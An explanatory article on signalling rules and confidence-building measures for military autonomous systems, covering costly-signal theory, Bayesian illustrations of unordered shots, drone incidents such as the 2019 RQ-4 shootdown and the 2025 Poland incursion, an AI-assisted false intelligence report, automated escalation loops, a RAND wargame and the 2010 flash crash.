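# Signalling rules for military AI and the prevention of inadvertent escalation

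## Signals of force, escalation and autonomous systems

Signalling rules for military AI are agreements between states, or declarations by a single state, about how uncrewed and autonomous weapons behave near an opponent's forces. They are meant to keep a misread movement or shot from starting a fight that neither government wanted. States have long judged each other's intentions partly by what their ships and aircraft do, and this becomes harder when they can't be sure that a person chose the action.

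An uncrewed patrol boat in disputed water might turn toward a foreign warship and hold its new course. It may be approaching to photograph the hull number, avoiding a fishing net, starting an attack or responding to a faulty sensor. An officer ashore may have ordered the turn as a signal, or nobody ashore may know about it yet. The warship's captain knows the boat's bearing and range but not the reason for the turn, and has a few seconds to turn away, call on the radio, fire a warning burst or destroy the boat. The boat's owners will then try to infer the captain's intentions from that response.

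### How force communicates

The idea that military acts carry messages owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the enemy wants. Coercion uses the power to hurt in order to change what the enemy chooses, and it works best while the violence stays in reserve. It depends on the victim knowing what the other side wants and believing both that refusal will bring pain and that compliance will avert it.

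A signal of force here means a military act, violent or not, from which an opponent infers intent or resolve. The publisher's summary of the book, reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative, gives the American moves in the Berlin and Cuban crises as examples. These moves were both preparations for combat and messages to the Soviet Union, which received them through its own military intelligence. The sender therefore controls the act but not the intelligence report that reaches the opponent's leaders.

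Many soldiers dislike this account. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, observes that few officers regard killing and dying as merely a way to communicate. Schelling himself granted that a good deal of violence is wanton or meaningless, without a shrewd purpose, but opponents tend to find one anyway. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000), a survey of the political scientist's work, reports his finding that leaders overestimate how much an adversary intends the harm it does and underestimate how much it is reacting to their own moves, so the captain in the example may never consider that the boat turned because his ship did.

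A message also has to be believable. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that a state needs more than military capability to persuade others it is willing to fight abroad. It must also have the intention, or deliberately acquire it, and convey it persuasively. But a bluffing state can announce intentions as easily as a sincere one. As Snyder recounts, Jervis addressed this problem in 1970 by distinguishing signals, which are easy to produce, from indices, which demand too much of the actor, or are too much a part of what it is, to be faked. A foreign ministry's warning is a signal. Calling reservists away from their jobs for two months comes closer to an index, because a government with no intention of fighting would hesitate to accept the expense and disruption.

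Snyder equates Jervis's signals and indices with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals, respectively. A costly signal is one that a state unwilling to follow through would find too expensive or risky to send. The match is loose because an index need not be sent deliberately. A fleet's poor maintenance, for example, is evidence of how it would fight, but it isn't meant as a message to an enemy.

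By this test, the patrol boat's turn towards the warship is weak evidence, because the owner of an uncrewed boat risks only a hull, while a crew would risk their lives. Threats against an uncrewed boat are also weaker. Schelling compared coercion to claiming the right of way at a junction, where one driver threatens a crash and hopes that the other values his car or his limbs, sees the danger and has control of his vehicle. He added that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." That claim is too strong for a patrol boat, since its owner paid for it and would rather keep it. But a warning shot would frighten a helmsman at once, whereas a person ashore has to learn of it over a data link that may be down.

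### Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation

*AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines escalation as an expansion in the scope or intensity of what states do to each other. It happens when one state crosses a threshold, and much depends on whether the other side sees the threshold in the same place. Puscas also points to newer research that finds decision makers regard some technologies as more escalatory than others even when the effects are comparable.

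In deliberate escalation, the simplest case, a state knowingly crosses a threshold to send a message or gain an advantage. The United States did this when it bombed North Vietnam. Schelling thought the campaign was meant to influence North Vietnam's decisions as much as to destroy its bridges.

Accidental escalation starts from an unplanned event, such as a malfunction, a collision or a false alarm. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident as its example. Bad weather, false radar returns and high tension led American forces to report a torpedo-boat attack that appears never to have happened, and the United States went on to fight North Vietnam directly.

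Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not expect its opponent to see the act as escalatory. CNAS gives the example of Germany's march through Belgium in 1914, which Berlin planned without foreseeing that Britain would treat it as a cause for war.

Neither Tonkin nor 1914 is a clear example, as CNAS partly acknowledges. It classes Tonkin as an accident in one note, but in the preceding note it calls the episode "(somewhat) inadvertent" and adds that the US defense secretary appears to have lied to Congress and the public to advance his own agenda. The false alarm created an opportunity, and people chose how to use it. CNAS also reports that many historians think Germany was looking for a war with Russia and France in 1914, so only Britain's entry fits the definition. The labels "accidental" and "inadvertent" describe single steps in a chain of events better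 than whole wars.

"Inadvertent escalation" also has a narrower meaning in nuclear strategy. Barry Posen, a political scientist, used it for cases in which conventional operations threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. A navy hunting enemy submarines might sink some that carry nuclear missiles, and the enemy might then fear that it was about to lose its deterrent. The broader definition covers Posen's cases as well as many events with no nuclear element.

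Autonomous systems make it harder to distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. If a faulty sensor turned the patrol boat, any resulting escalation would be accidental. If an officer ordered the turn to get a better photograph and expected no alarm, it would be inadvertent. The case is harder to classify if the software worked as designed but picked a turn nobody had foreseen, because someone deliberately sent the boat but nobody planned the turn. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre write in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that an autonomous system can follow its programming without malfunctioning and still do something its commander would not have wanted from a human in the same position.

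Few major wars have begun with an accident or a misjudged encounter, as both CNAS (2024) and Puscas acknowledge. Puscas attributes this partly to people, who more often than not have looked for a way out when tension was very high. The record is therefore a poor guide to encounters in which software makes the early moves.

The danger of a small incident also depends on what each side stands to lose by waiting. Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side gains by striking first or reacting in haste. That stability looks fragile at sea in the western Pacific. CNAS (2024) argues that the side that attacks effectively first tends to win naval battles fought with missiles, and that a smaller navy could become the larger one within minutes by launching a surprise salvo. China's ballistic and hypersonic missiles would do the most damage to aircraft still parked together and ships still at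 their piers. A government that thinks an attack may be under way therefore has a reason not to spend long checking whether the patrol boat malfunctioned.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon with nobody aboard. Under remote control, a person elsewhere steers it. A person was remotely flying the American MQ-9 Reaper drone that a Russian military aircraft struck over the Black Sea in March 2023, so both aircraft had human pilots. An automated system carries out a fixed routine, as an autopilot does when it holds a heading. An autonomous system, once activated, selects some of its own actions without a person approving each one. Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area and picks out its own target, already does this.

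A system can be autonomous without machine learning, by following a long list of hand-written rules. Horowitz and Scharre warn that even rule-based systems can be complex enough to surprise the people who deploy them.

The warship's crew can hardly see these distinctions from the bridge. Because autonomy depends mostly on software, CNAS (2024) expects autonomous weapons to look essentially the same as remotely piloted ones, and it lists a vehicle's mode of control among the facts that rivals could not readily verify. The mode may also change mid-voyage if a boat loses its communications link and continues on its own. In a war, each side would probably try to disrupt the other's communications, which gives both a reason to build vehicles that can operate without them.

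AI can enter the encounter at three points, of which the platform that acts is the most visible. Horowitz and Scharre ask whether, when an autonomous system opens fire, the other side should take that as an intentional signal from the opposing leadership or as an accident. They acknowledge that the problem is old, since governments have never been certain that a rival's troops were following their leaders' guidance. Autonomy adds the possibility that no human intended the act.

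Automation can also enter military decisions less obviously, through software that advises commanders. Puscas describes a company's April 2023 demonstration of battle-management software in which a language model collects intelligence, answers an officer's queries and generates courses of action. An officer who accepts such a recommendation intends the act in the sense that he ordered it, but his reasons may come from a ranking he had no time to question. Puscas notes that people under high stress may trust AI systems more. According to Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, automation is likely to spread from targeting into command and control, where it affects how far the resulting acts can be called intentional.

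Militaries may also use AI to interpret the other side's actions. Puscas records that in July 2023 the US Army asked industry for software to forecast enemy actions in real time. Early-warning systems serve a similar purpose. Horowitz and Scharre see clear value in such tools but recommend caution for two reasons. First, machine learning needs many examples, and the events that matter most here, such as a nuclear attack, are rare or have never happened. Second, older warning systems without AI have a history of false alarms, and people tend to defer to a machine's output.

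Human interpretation is also imperfect. Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organisational interests shape which indicators observers find credible, so political leaders and intelligence agencies can draw different conclusions about the same adversary. A model trained on one agency's files would presumably reproduce that agency's habits of interpretation.

All three could be involved in the example. The boat's navigation software turns it, a classifier on the warship labels the turn an attack run, and a decision aid puts "engage" at the top of the captain's list. The captain may then be the only person involved who has formed an intention, and he has based it on machine outputs.

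### Why crises need their own rules

The captain acts under rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when and how its forces may use force. Where those orders let him fire first, he normally has to find hostile intent, meaning he must judge from another force's behaviour that it is about to attack. In peacetime or a crisis, whether he may fire first depends almost entirely on this judgement. In open war he mostly doesn't need to make it, because he may attack an enemy warship for what it is.

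Most proposed rules on autonomous weapons, including those before the UN talks in Geneva, concern conduct in war, for instance whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian. A weapon that can do this could still start a war by firing on a lawful military target at the wrong time. It could even start one without firing. Horowitz and Scharre point out that an uncrewed vehicle that strays into another state's territory can raise tension and inflame public opinion.

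Horowitz and Scharre illustrate the special difficulty of a crisis with the order "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." An experienced officer can work with that order and disregard part of his guidance when it no longer fits. A programmed system follows its instructions, so a government that deploys one in a crisis commits itself in advance to what those instructions say. It may also be unable to recall the system if the communications link fails, even after leaders have agreed to stop. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in early 2021 that the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance at all. That claim is now out of date, since language models accept such an order in plain words, but it is uncertain whether they would apply it as a careful officer would.

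States have mostly used confidence-building measures (CBMs) for this sort of problem, which are arrangements to share information, notify, communicate or restrain behaviour so that rivals misjudge each other less. Horowitz and Scharre follow the scholar Marie-France Desjardins in sorting CBMs into information-sharing and communication, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. Examples include the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 and INCSEA, the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea.

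Arms control, by contrast, covers agreements not to develop, produce, field or use certain weapons, or certain features or applications of them. A confidence-building measure (CBM) need not require states to give up any weapons. The two categories can overlap, however. CNAS (2024) proposes as a CBM a promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships and aircraft, which would count as arms control under Horowitz and Scharre's definition.

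CBMs depend on both sides wanting to avoid a fight, and they do little to restrain a state that has decided to escalate. The agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes on their border in 2020, though they may have kept the death toll down, since the troops largely fought with fists and clubs rather than firearms. CNAS (2024) expects rules for uncrewed systems to have similar limits. In a full-blown crisis, one or both governments might set the rules aside because an uncrewed vehicle offers a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to act forcefully without risking a crew. CNAS therefore sees the rules as most valuable in calmer periods, when they might make such a crisis less likely.

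## How an opponent reads an act of force by a machine

The political scientist James Fearon divided costly signals in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) according to when the sender bears the loss. A government sinks costs when it spends at the outset, whatever happens next, for instance by sending a fleet abroad. It ties its hands when it exposes itself to a later penalty that applies only if it fails to do what it said. A president who publicly promises to defend an ally has tied his hands, because voters may punish him for backing down, a punishment Fearon calls audience costs.

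Some acts are expensive and also make fighting more attractive to the country that takes them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI, takes up Fearon's example of mobilising troops, which leaves a country better placed to win.

In Fearon's mathematical model of a crisis, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. A leader pays nothing for a public promise that works, whereas the money for a deployment is spent even if the opponent gives way. If the opponent doesn't give way, the promise makes it harder for the leader to back down. Fearon acknowledged that the result on bluffing is a puzzle, since leaders in real crises sometimes bluff.

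### What changes without a crew

Sending people into danger signals resolve, because a government that cared little about a dispute would not want to explain their deaths. The effect is similar to that of a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, though the risk is not quite a sunk cost, since the people usually come home. An uncrewed system puts only hardware at risk, and hardware prices vary enormously. The US Navy's RQ-4 surveillance drone cost more than $100 million, so risking one still shows some resolve, while the Gerbera, a Russian decoy made largely of foam and plywood, costs very little.

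Observers also judge resolve from how a vehicle moves. A pilot who holds a collision course is risking his own life, and the other pilot takes that into account. Horowitz and Scharre, in their 2021 report for CNAS, note that AI agents in dogfighting trials have used different tactics from people because they can put themselves at greater risk. An opponent who judges such flying by human standards may see determination, or the start of an attack, when the program only assigns a low value to the aircraft.

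The presence of a crew can also commit a government to respond to an attack. By Schelling's account, the small American garrison in Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its soldiers could die there, and Washington could hardly have ignored their deaths. A line of drones around a disputed island is a poor substitute for such a garrison, because an opponent can destroy every drone without killing anybody, and the owner's public may not demand revenge.

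A pre-programmed response has the opposite effect. Suppose a government announces that its patrol boats will fire on any vessel that comes within two miles, and that no officer can countermand them. A leader who would privately rather let an intruder pass has given up that choice, so the threat no longer depends on his willingness to carry it out. The advance commitment that worries Horowitz and Scharre therefore binds a leader more tightly than Fearon's audience costs, because it rules out retreat rather than penalizing it. Patell and Guest distinguish the two, using the term "foreclosure guarantees" for acts that make an option difficult or impossible. They have in mind a promise not to attack, but the logic applies equally well to a threat.

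Such a threat deters only if the rival knows about the program and believes that nobody can change it. Both conditions are hard to meet. The rival can't see the software, and publishing it would help the rival evade or provoke the boats. A boat with a working data link can also receive new instructions. Patell and Guest describe a related "type shift" problem: a signal that would be credible if a state's intentions stayed fixed may fail because officials leave or change their minds. With autonomous boats, a software update could change how a whole fleet behaves overnight. A pre-programmed response may therefore commit a government more firmly than a speech would and still not persuade the rival. In that case, it raises the risk of war without adding any deterrence.

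### How much one shot reveals

Before judging how resolved the sender is, an opponent has to decide whether anyone ordered the act. This can be unclear even when a human crew carried it out. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without authority from Moscow, killing its pilot. Some of President Kennedy's advisers thought the Soviet leadership had ordered the attack, but Kennedy held off retaliating.

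Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what happens when unordered shots become more common. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that in a tense encounter there is a 5% chance that the other side has ordered an attack, and that an ordered attack produces a shot 90% of the time. When nobody has ordered an attack, a crewed ship still fires 0.2% of the time, through panic, misunderstanding or a fault. The chance that someone ordered a given shot is the share of all shots that come from ordered attacks:

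P(ordered | shot) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.002) = 0.045 / 0.0469 ≈ 96%

Now put an autonomous system in the ship's place and let it fire without orders 2% of the time:

P(ordered | shot) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 70%

In 10,000 such encounters, 500 involve an ordered attack, and 450 of those result in a shot. The other 9,500 result in 19 unordered shots if the ships have crews and 190 if they are autonomous.

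The answer also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand:

| Chance of an ordered attack before the shot | Chance after a shot from a crewed ship | Chance after a shot from an autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 31% |
| 5% | 96% | 70% |
| 20% | 99% | 92% |

In a calm period, a shot from this machine is more likely to be an accident than an attack. In a severe crisis, when a mistaken retaliation would do the most harm, the victim will probably conclude that it was an attack, whether a person or a machine fired.

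Doubt about whether a shot was deliberate can still prevent some fights. If a government thinks that retaliating for an accident would be four times as bad as letting a real attack pass, it should retaliate only when it is more than 80% sure the attack was real. If it put the chance of a real attack at 5% before the shot, it would retaliate against the crewed ship but not against the machine, whose shot is more likely to have been an accident.

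The same doubt also protects a government that orders an attack. In the example, autonomous systems fire 640 shots, 450 of them on orders, so a victim that excuses every shot to avoid 190 mistaken retaliations leaves 450 attacks unanswered. The owner's claim of a malfunction helps little, because a government that had ordered the shot would say the same. Rivals may also notice that the victim doesn't retaliate, and order attacks more often. If the starting chance rises from 5% to 10% as a result, the chance that a machine's shot was ordered rises to 83%. The government with the 80% threshold would then start retaliating, including after real accidents.

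Other evidence can make up for the lost information. An observation ten times as likely during an ordered attack as otherwise, such as the rival's missile crews moving to firing positions, would bring the 70% back up to 96%. A second shot from another boat would raise the 70% to 99% if the two boats err independently, but it may add almost nothing if both run the same faulty software.

The example assumes that machines misfire more often than crews do. A well-tested machine might misfire less often, and its shots would then be stronger evidence of an order. The example also treats every shot as either ordered or unordered. A boat that fires under the two-mile rule above fits neither description well, because the government chose the rule months ago but nobody decided to fire at this particular ship.

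### Whether losing a machine calms a crisis

For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through crisis scenarios in which an opponent had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The players who had lost a drone responded with more restraint, which Lin-Greenberg calls "remote-controlled restraint." He backed up the games with a survey experiment and case studies. Wargames let a researcher hear players explain their reasons to one another, but they involve few groups, and the players know that nobody will die. The drones were also remotely piloted, and the players were reacting to the loss of one, so the result doesn't show how people would react if an autonomous machine fired on them.

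Amy Zegart, another political scientist, disputes the premise that a cheap weapon makes a weak signal. She argues in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020) that a state able to punish an opponent at little cost can keep doing so for years, and that the opponent knows it. Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible to them than theorists had assumed, while threats to use drones could be highly credible. Officers answering questions about hypothetical threats may not judge as a head of government would in a crisis. Cheap armed drones are good evidence that a state can keep up a bombing campaign, but poorer evidence that it would accept a larger war over a reef.

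The best-known real case fits Lin-Greenberg's result, though other explanations are possible. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US RQ-4 drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Washington said the drone was in international airspace, while Tehran said it was in Iran's. The head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the shootdown a clear message to America. President Trump nevertheless suggested that an Iranian officer had made a mistake, and said a pilot aboard would have made a big difference. By his own account, he then approved strikes on Iranian sites but called them off ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The United States imposed new sanctions instead, and American newspapers reported a cyberattack on Iranian military computers.

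The episode shows how freely a recipient can interpret a signal. People had fired the missile and their commander had claimed it as a message, yet Trump still allowed that it might have been an accident. He also had other reasons to hold back, including his dislike of Middle Eastern wars and divisions among his advisers, so nobody can tell how much it mattered that the aircraft had no crew. Events six months later suggest that it mattered somewhat. After a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, the United States bombed the militia it held responsible and, within days, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. But that crisis also included an attack on the US embassy in Baghdad, so the comparison is loose.

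Restraint after each loss may not reduce the overall danger, because a state that risks no crew may probe more often. Suppose a state flies 20 crewed missions a year near a rival, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a serious fight. If drones cut that chance to 1 in 5,000 but the state flies 200 missions, the expected number of fights doubles, from 0.02 to 0.04 a year. Lin-Greenberg's games cannot show whether the overall danger rises or falls, because they begin after the aircraft is down.

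The absence of a crew also affects the defender's decision to fire. An Iranian commander said in 2019 that an American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying near the RQ-4 and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. If that is true, it was easier for Iran to shoot down the drone, and for the United States to forgive the loss, because no one was aboard. Horowitz and Scharre list the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz as places where drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents. Some owners also try to deter others from shooting down their drones. In 2013, when Japan was considering firing on foreign drones that ignored warnings, China's defence ministry said it would regard this as an act of war. Such threats make it harder for a government to accept a loss that it might otherwise have overlooked.

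### The drones that entered Poland

During a large Russian air attack on Ukraine on the night of 9–10 September 2025, about twenty drones crossed into Poland, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Poland's government called the incursion deliberate. Russia's defence ministry denied planning to hit targets in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had thrown the drones off course. Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but Polish leaders publicly rejected that explanation. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, called the incursion reckless whether or not Russia had intended it.

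The number of drones was strong evidence for Poland's view, because one drone can easily stray but twenty independent navigation failures in a night are very unlikely. However, jamming can divert many aircraft at once, just as faulty software can make two patrol boats fire. Many of the drones were unarmed Gerberas, which could have been decoys that strayed from the raid on Ukraine. They could also have been a test of Polish air defences, since a state that wanted to probe without starting a war would leave out the explosives. The damage to a house in the village of Wyryki looked like a drone strike until Polish journalists reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had probably caused it.

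The route stored in a recovered drone might show whether someone had programmed it to enter Poland, but investigators can examine it only after the pilots have decided whether to shoot. Poland and its allies acted without establishing whether the incursion was deliberate. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member may do when it feels threatened, and did not invoke the collective defence clause in Article 5. Two days later NATO announced more air defences along its eastern flank. Both steps made sense whether the drones had strayed or been sent. If Russia was probing, it learned something about how NATO responds and lost little by doing so.

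### When software interprets the opponent

In the cases so far, people judged what a machine or its owner had meant. Software can also make that judgement, and it may be wrong. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation published on 18 September.

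The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) relays CNN's account of the events. An analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the ship's cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, the kind that military officials trust. Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation, and discovered both the error and the chatbot's part in it.

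Repetition has since made the story look better supported than it is. War on the Rocks (2026) repeats that the report nearly "started a war" without naming CNN. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate, but according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their letter rests on public reports and the material they released does not independently establish the failure. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, may know more than he can publish, but the letter does not count as a second public source.

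CNN's sourcing is stronger for some parts of the story than for others. Four unnamed people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said military aircraft were in the air. Only one person said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* adds that the ship's name, the exact date and the AI tool are not public. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command for the Pacific answered CNN's request for comment.

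There is therefore fairly good evidence that a false, AI-assisted report set an operation in motion, but weaker evidence of how close the boarding came to happening. The claim that it nearly led to war is one source's opinion. American intelligence made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when Washington accused the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. Beijing protested bitterly, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than a negotiated search in port, so the precedent does not prove that the 2026 operation would have ended quietly.

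The senators' other example, reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data in a strike at Minab, in Iran, is weaker evidence of an AI error. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people instead. Former military leaders told Semafor that the Revolutionary Guards complex there would have been chosen as a target in advance from intelligence and satellite imagery, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

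Searches for rare events are especially prone to the kind of error in the ship story. Suppose one ship in a thousand carries nuclear components, and software flags nine in ten of those ships but also wrongly flags one in a hundred of the rest. Only about 8% of the flagged ships would be carrying nuclear components. An analyst who knew these figures would treat a flag as a reason to look further. But an officer who receives a finished report in the usual format sees no error rate, and the officer in this case may not have known that software had made the identification.

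Checks could catch such errors, but officials told CNN that checking is uneven. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* relays their complaint that different parts of the government use different tools and have no single standard for verifying the output. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, and one said similar fabrications had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. These are insiders' impressions rather than measured error rates.

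Better software could also prevent misreadings. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that AI used to collect and analyse intelligence might help governments judge each other's military capabilities more accurately and so avoid some conflicts. That benefit depends on somebody having time to question a surprising result. Planning the interception took long enough for officials to go back to the analyst's work, but a captain whose classifier labels an approaching boat an attacker may have only seconds.

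## How automated responses feed on each other

A captain who misreads one boat can stop after one shot, but when software responds on both sides, each response becomes the next act that the other side has to interpret. A small error can then grow with every exchange, although nobody has chosen a larger fight. The extreme case is called a "flash war", after the 2010 flash crash in the American stock market. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes it in a summary of the dangers people attribute to military AI.

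### One pass through the loop

Suppose two rival states each keep an uncrewed patrol boat near the same reef, and the northern boat comes within 300 metres of the southern one to photograph it. The southern boat's sensors may exaggerate the approach, for instance if the radar and the camera log one vessel as two. Its classifier then labels the approach, and engineers who fear losing the boat more than they fear a false alarm will bias the classifier towards "attack". That bias is sensible for protecting one boat, but it makes the other side's actions look more threatening in every exchange the boat takes part in.

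The label triggers a response that planners wrote months earlier. They may have made each response slightly stronger than the act it answers, to discourage a repeat. Suppose the southern boat switches on its gun-aiming radar. The northern boat detects the beam, but its software doesn't connect the beam with the northern boat's own approach, and its list of responses may call for a warning shot.

A side that scales back its attacks may not end the exchange. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), defence researcher Burgess Laird warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might attack during a lull that the other side meant as an offer to talk. They might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to strike.

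### How small multiples add up

A simple model shows how much depends on small differences. Each side answers with a fixed multiple, k, of what it perceives, and it perceives m times what the other side did. An m of 1.1 means that it over-reads every act by 10%. If the first act has a size of 1, then after n responses:

size = (k × m)ⁿ

With one response every five seconds, three minutes allow 36 responses. The numbers are illustrative.

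| Response as a multiple of what each side perceives | Over-reading | Size after 5 responses | Size after 36 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | none | 2.5 | about 700 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1.6 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | none | 0.33 | 0.0003 |

If each response is 1.2 times as strong as the one before, the exchange doubles roughly every twenty seconds, while at 0.8 times it dies out. If both sides respond in exact proportion to what they perceive, but over-read each other's actions by 10%, the exchange still grows 31-fold. This should worry governments that consider themselves restrained. To offset the error, each side would have to respond with less than 91% of what it perceives.

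If one side responds at 1.2 times the intensity of the action it is answering and the other at 0.8 times, each pair of responses multiplies the intensity of the exchange by 0.96, and it falls by about half in three minutes. One government can therefore calm the exchange on its own if it accepts that its boats will always respond less strongly than the other side acted, though its rival may learn to exploit this restraint.

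Speed doesn't appear in the formula. Officers who took ten minutes over each response would reach the same 700 after six hours, but somebody would probably have called a minister by then. A forced pause provides some of that time. If both boats must stop after five responses, the 1.2 case will have reached about 2.5 when people take over. If they let the boats resume under the same settings, the growth continues from that level.

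The model leaves out a good deal. A turn, a radar beam and a missile don't fit on one scale, and real systems have thresholds. A boat programmed to ignore anything short of gunfire would not respond to the photography run, and the exchange would end there. But a threshold can also make a step far larger than 1.2, because the next option after a warning burst may be a missile.

The boats' weapons are limited too. If neither boat can respond at more than fifty times the level of the first act, the escalation stops at the 22nd response, in under two minutes, unless other boats and shore batteries join in. The model also leaves out people, who might end the exchange early or take it over and make it worse.

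Five seconds is too fast for much of naval combat, since ships need minutes to change position, but it better suits close-range gunfire and jamming. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, said in a 2020 analysis that waiting for a human decision would cause critical delay in cyber and electronic defence.

### RAND's 2020 wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore this problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, the lead author, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). It was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counter its power, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. The designers asked whether decisions made at machine speed could lead to equally fast escalation.

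In the moves the Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts, China declared it would impose its will on the region, and the United States then launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then exercised around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous, and China merely watched.

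China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on both fleets. The fleets withdrew with damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

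Wong says the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Players in the game did seem to care little about losing machines, as did Lin-Greenberg's players, but those losses led to human deaths. The jump after the first deaths looks more like a threshold effect than a response proportional to losses.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The sequence of moves only partly supports that conclusion. An AI chose the puzzling blockade, but Japan and the United States seem to have sunk the submarine after people decided they had tolerated enough. Misunderstanding and the low stakes of attacking machines explain much of the escalation without reference to five-second responses.

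In a RAND wargame, players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, although a real rival could not see such a setting from outside.

In the game, Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and put machines in the field, a mix that RAND considered less likely to escalate. China let machines make more of the decisions, while people crewed more of its ships. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the more cautious mix also left Japan and the United States reacting to Chinese moves. A military that drew lessons only from this game might decide to delegate more decisions to machines.

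One game can't show how often any of this would happen. RAND called its work exploratory and recommended further games. *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (Heath, 2023) cautions against using combat simulations to answer questions about deterrence or escalation control, because political questions need different information. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a game played once or twice is most useful for showing how and why players make their decisions. On that view, the American bewilderment at the one-ship blockade is a more useful finding than China's victory. Games can be run many more times with language models as the players, but *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) says that the source of the escalation in such games is still unknown.

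### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The main share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day when they dropped another 5–6% within minutes, according to the official report by the CFTC and SEC, the two American market regulators.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied trading in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. A mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers deal in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts, then sold them on. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, their selling added to the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

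These traders also passed contracts back and forth among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded 27,000 contracts for a net change of about 200. The fund's program applied its fixed multiple to a volume that greatly overstated real demand, much as the over-reading boats did. The regulators, quoted by the SEC Historical Society, warned that automated selling is especially dangerous when the program ignores price. A patrol boat whose rules count threats but ignore the political cost of a response would have a similar defect.

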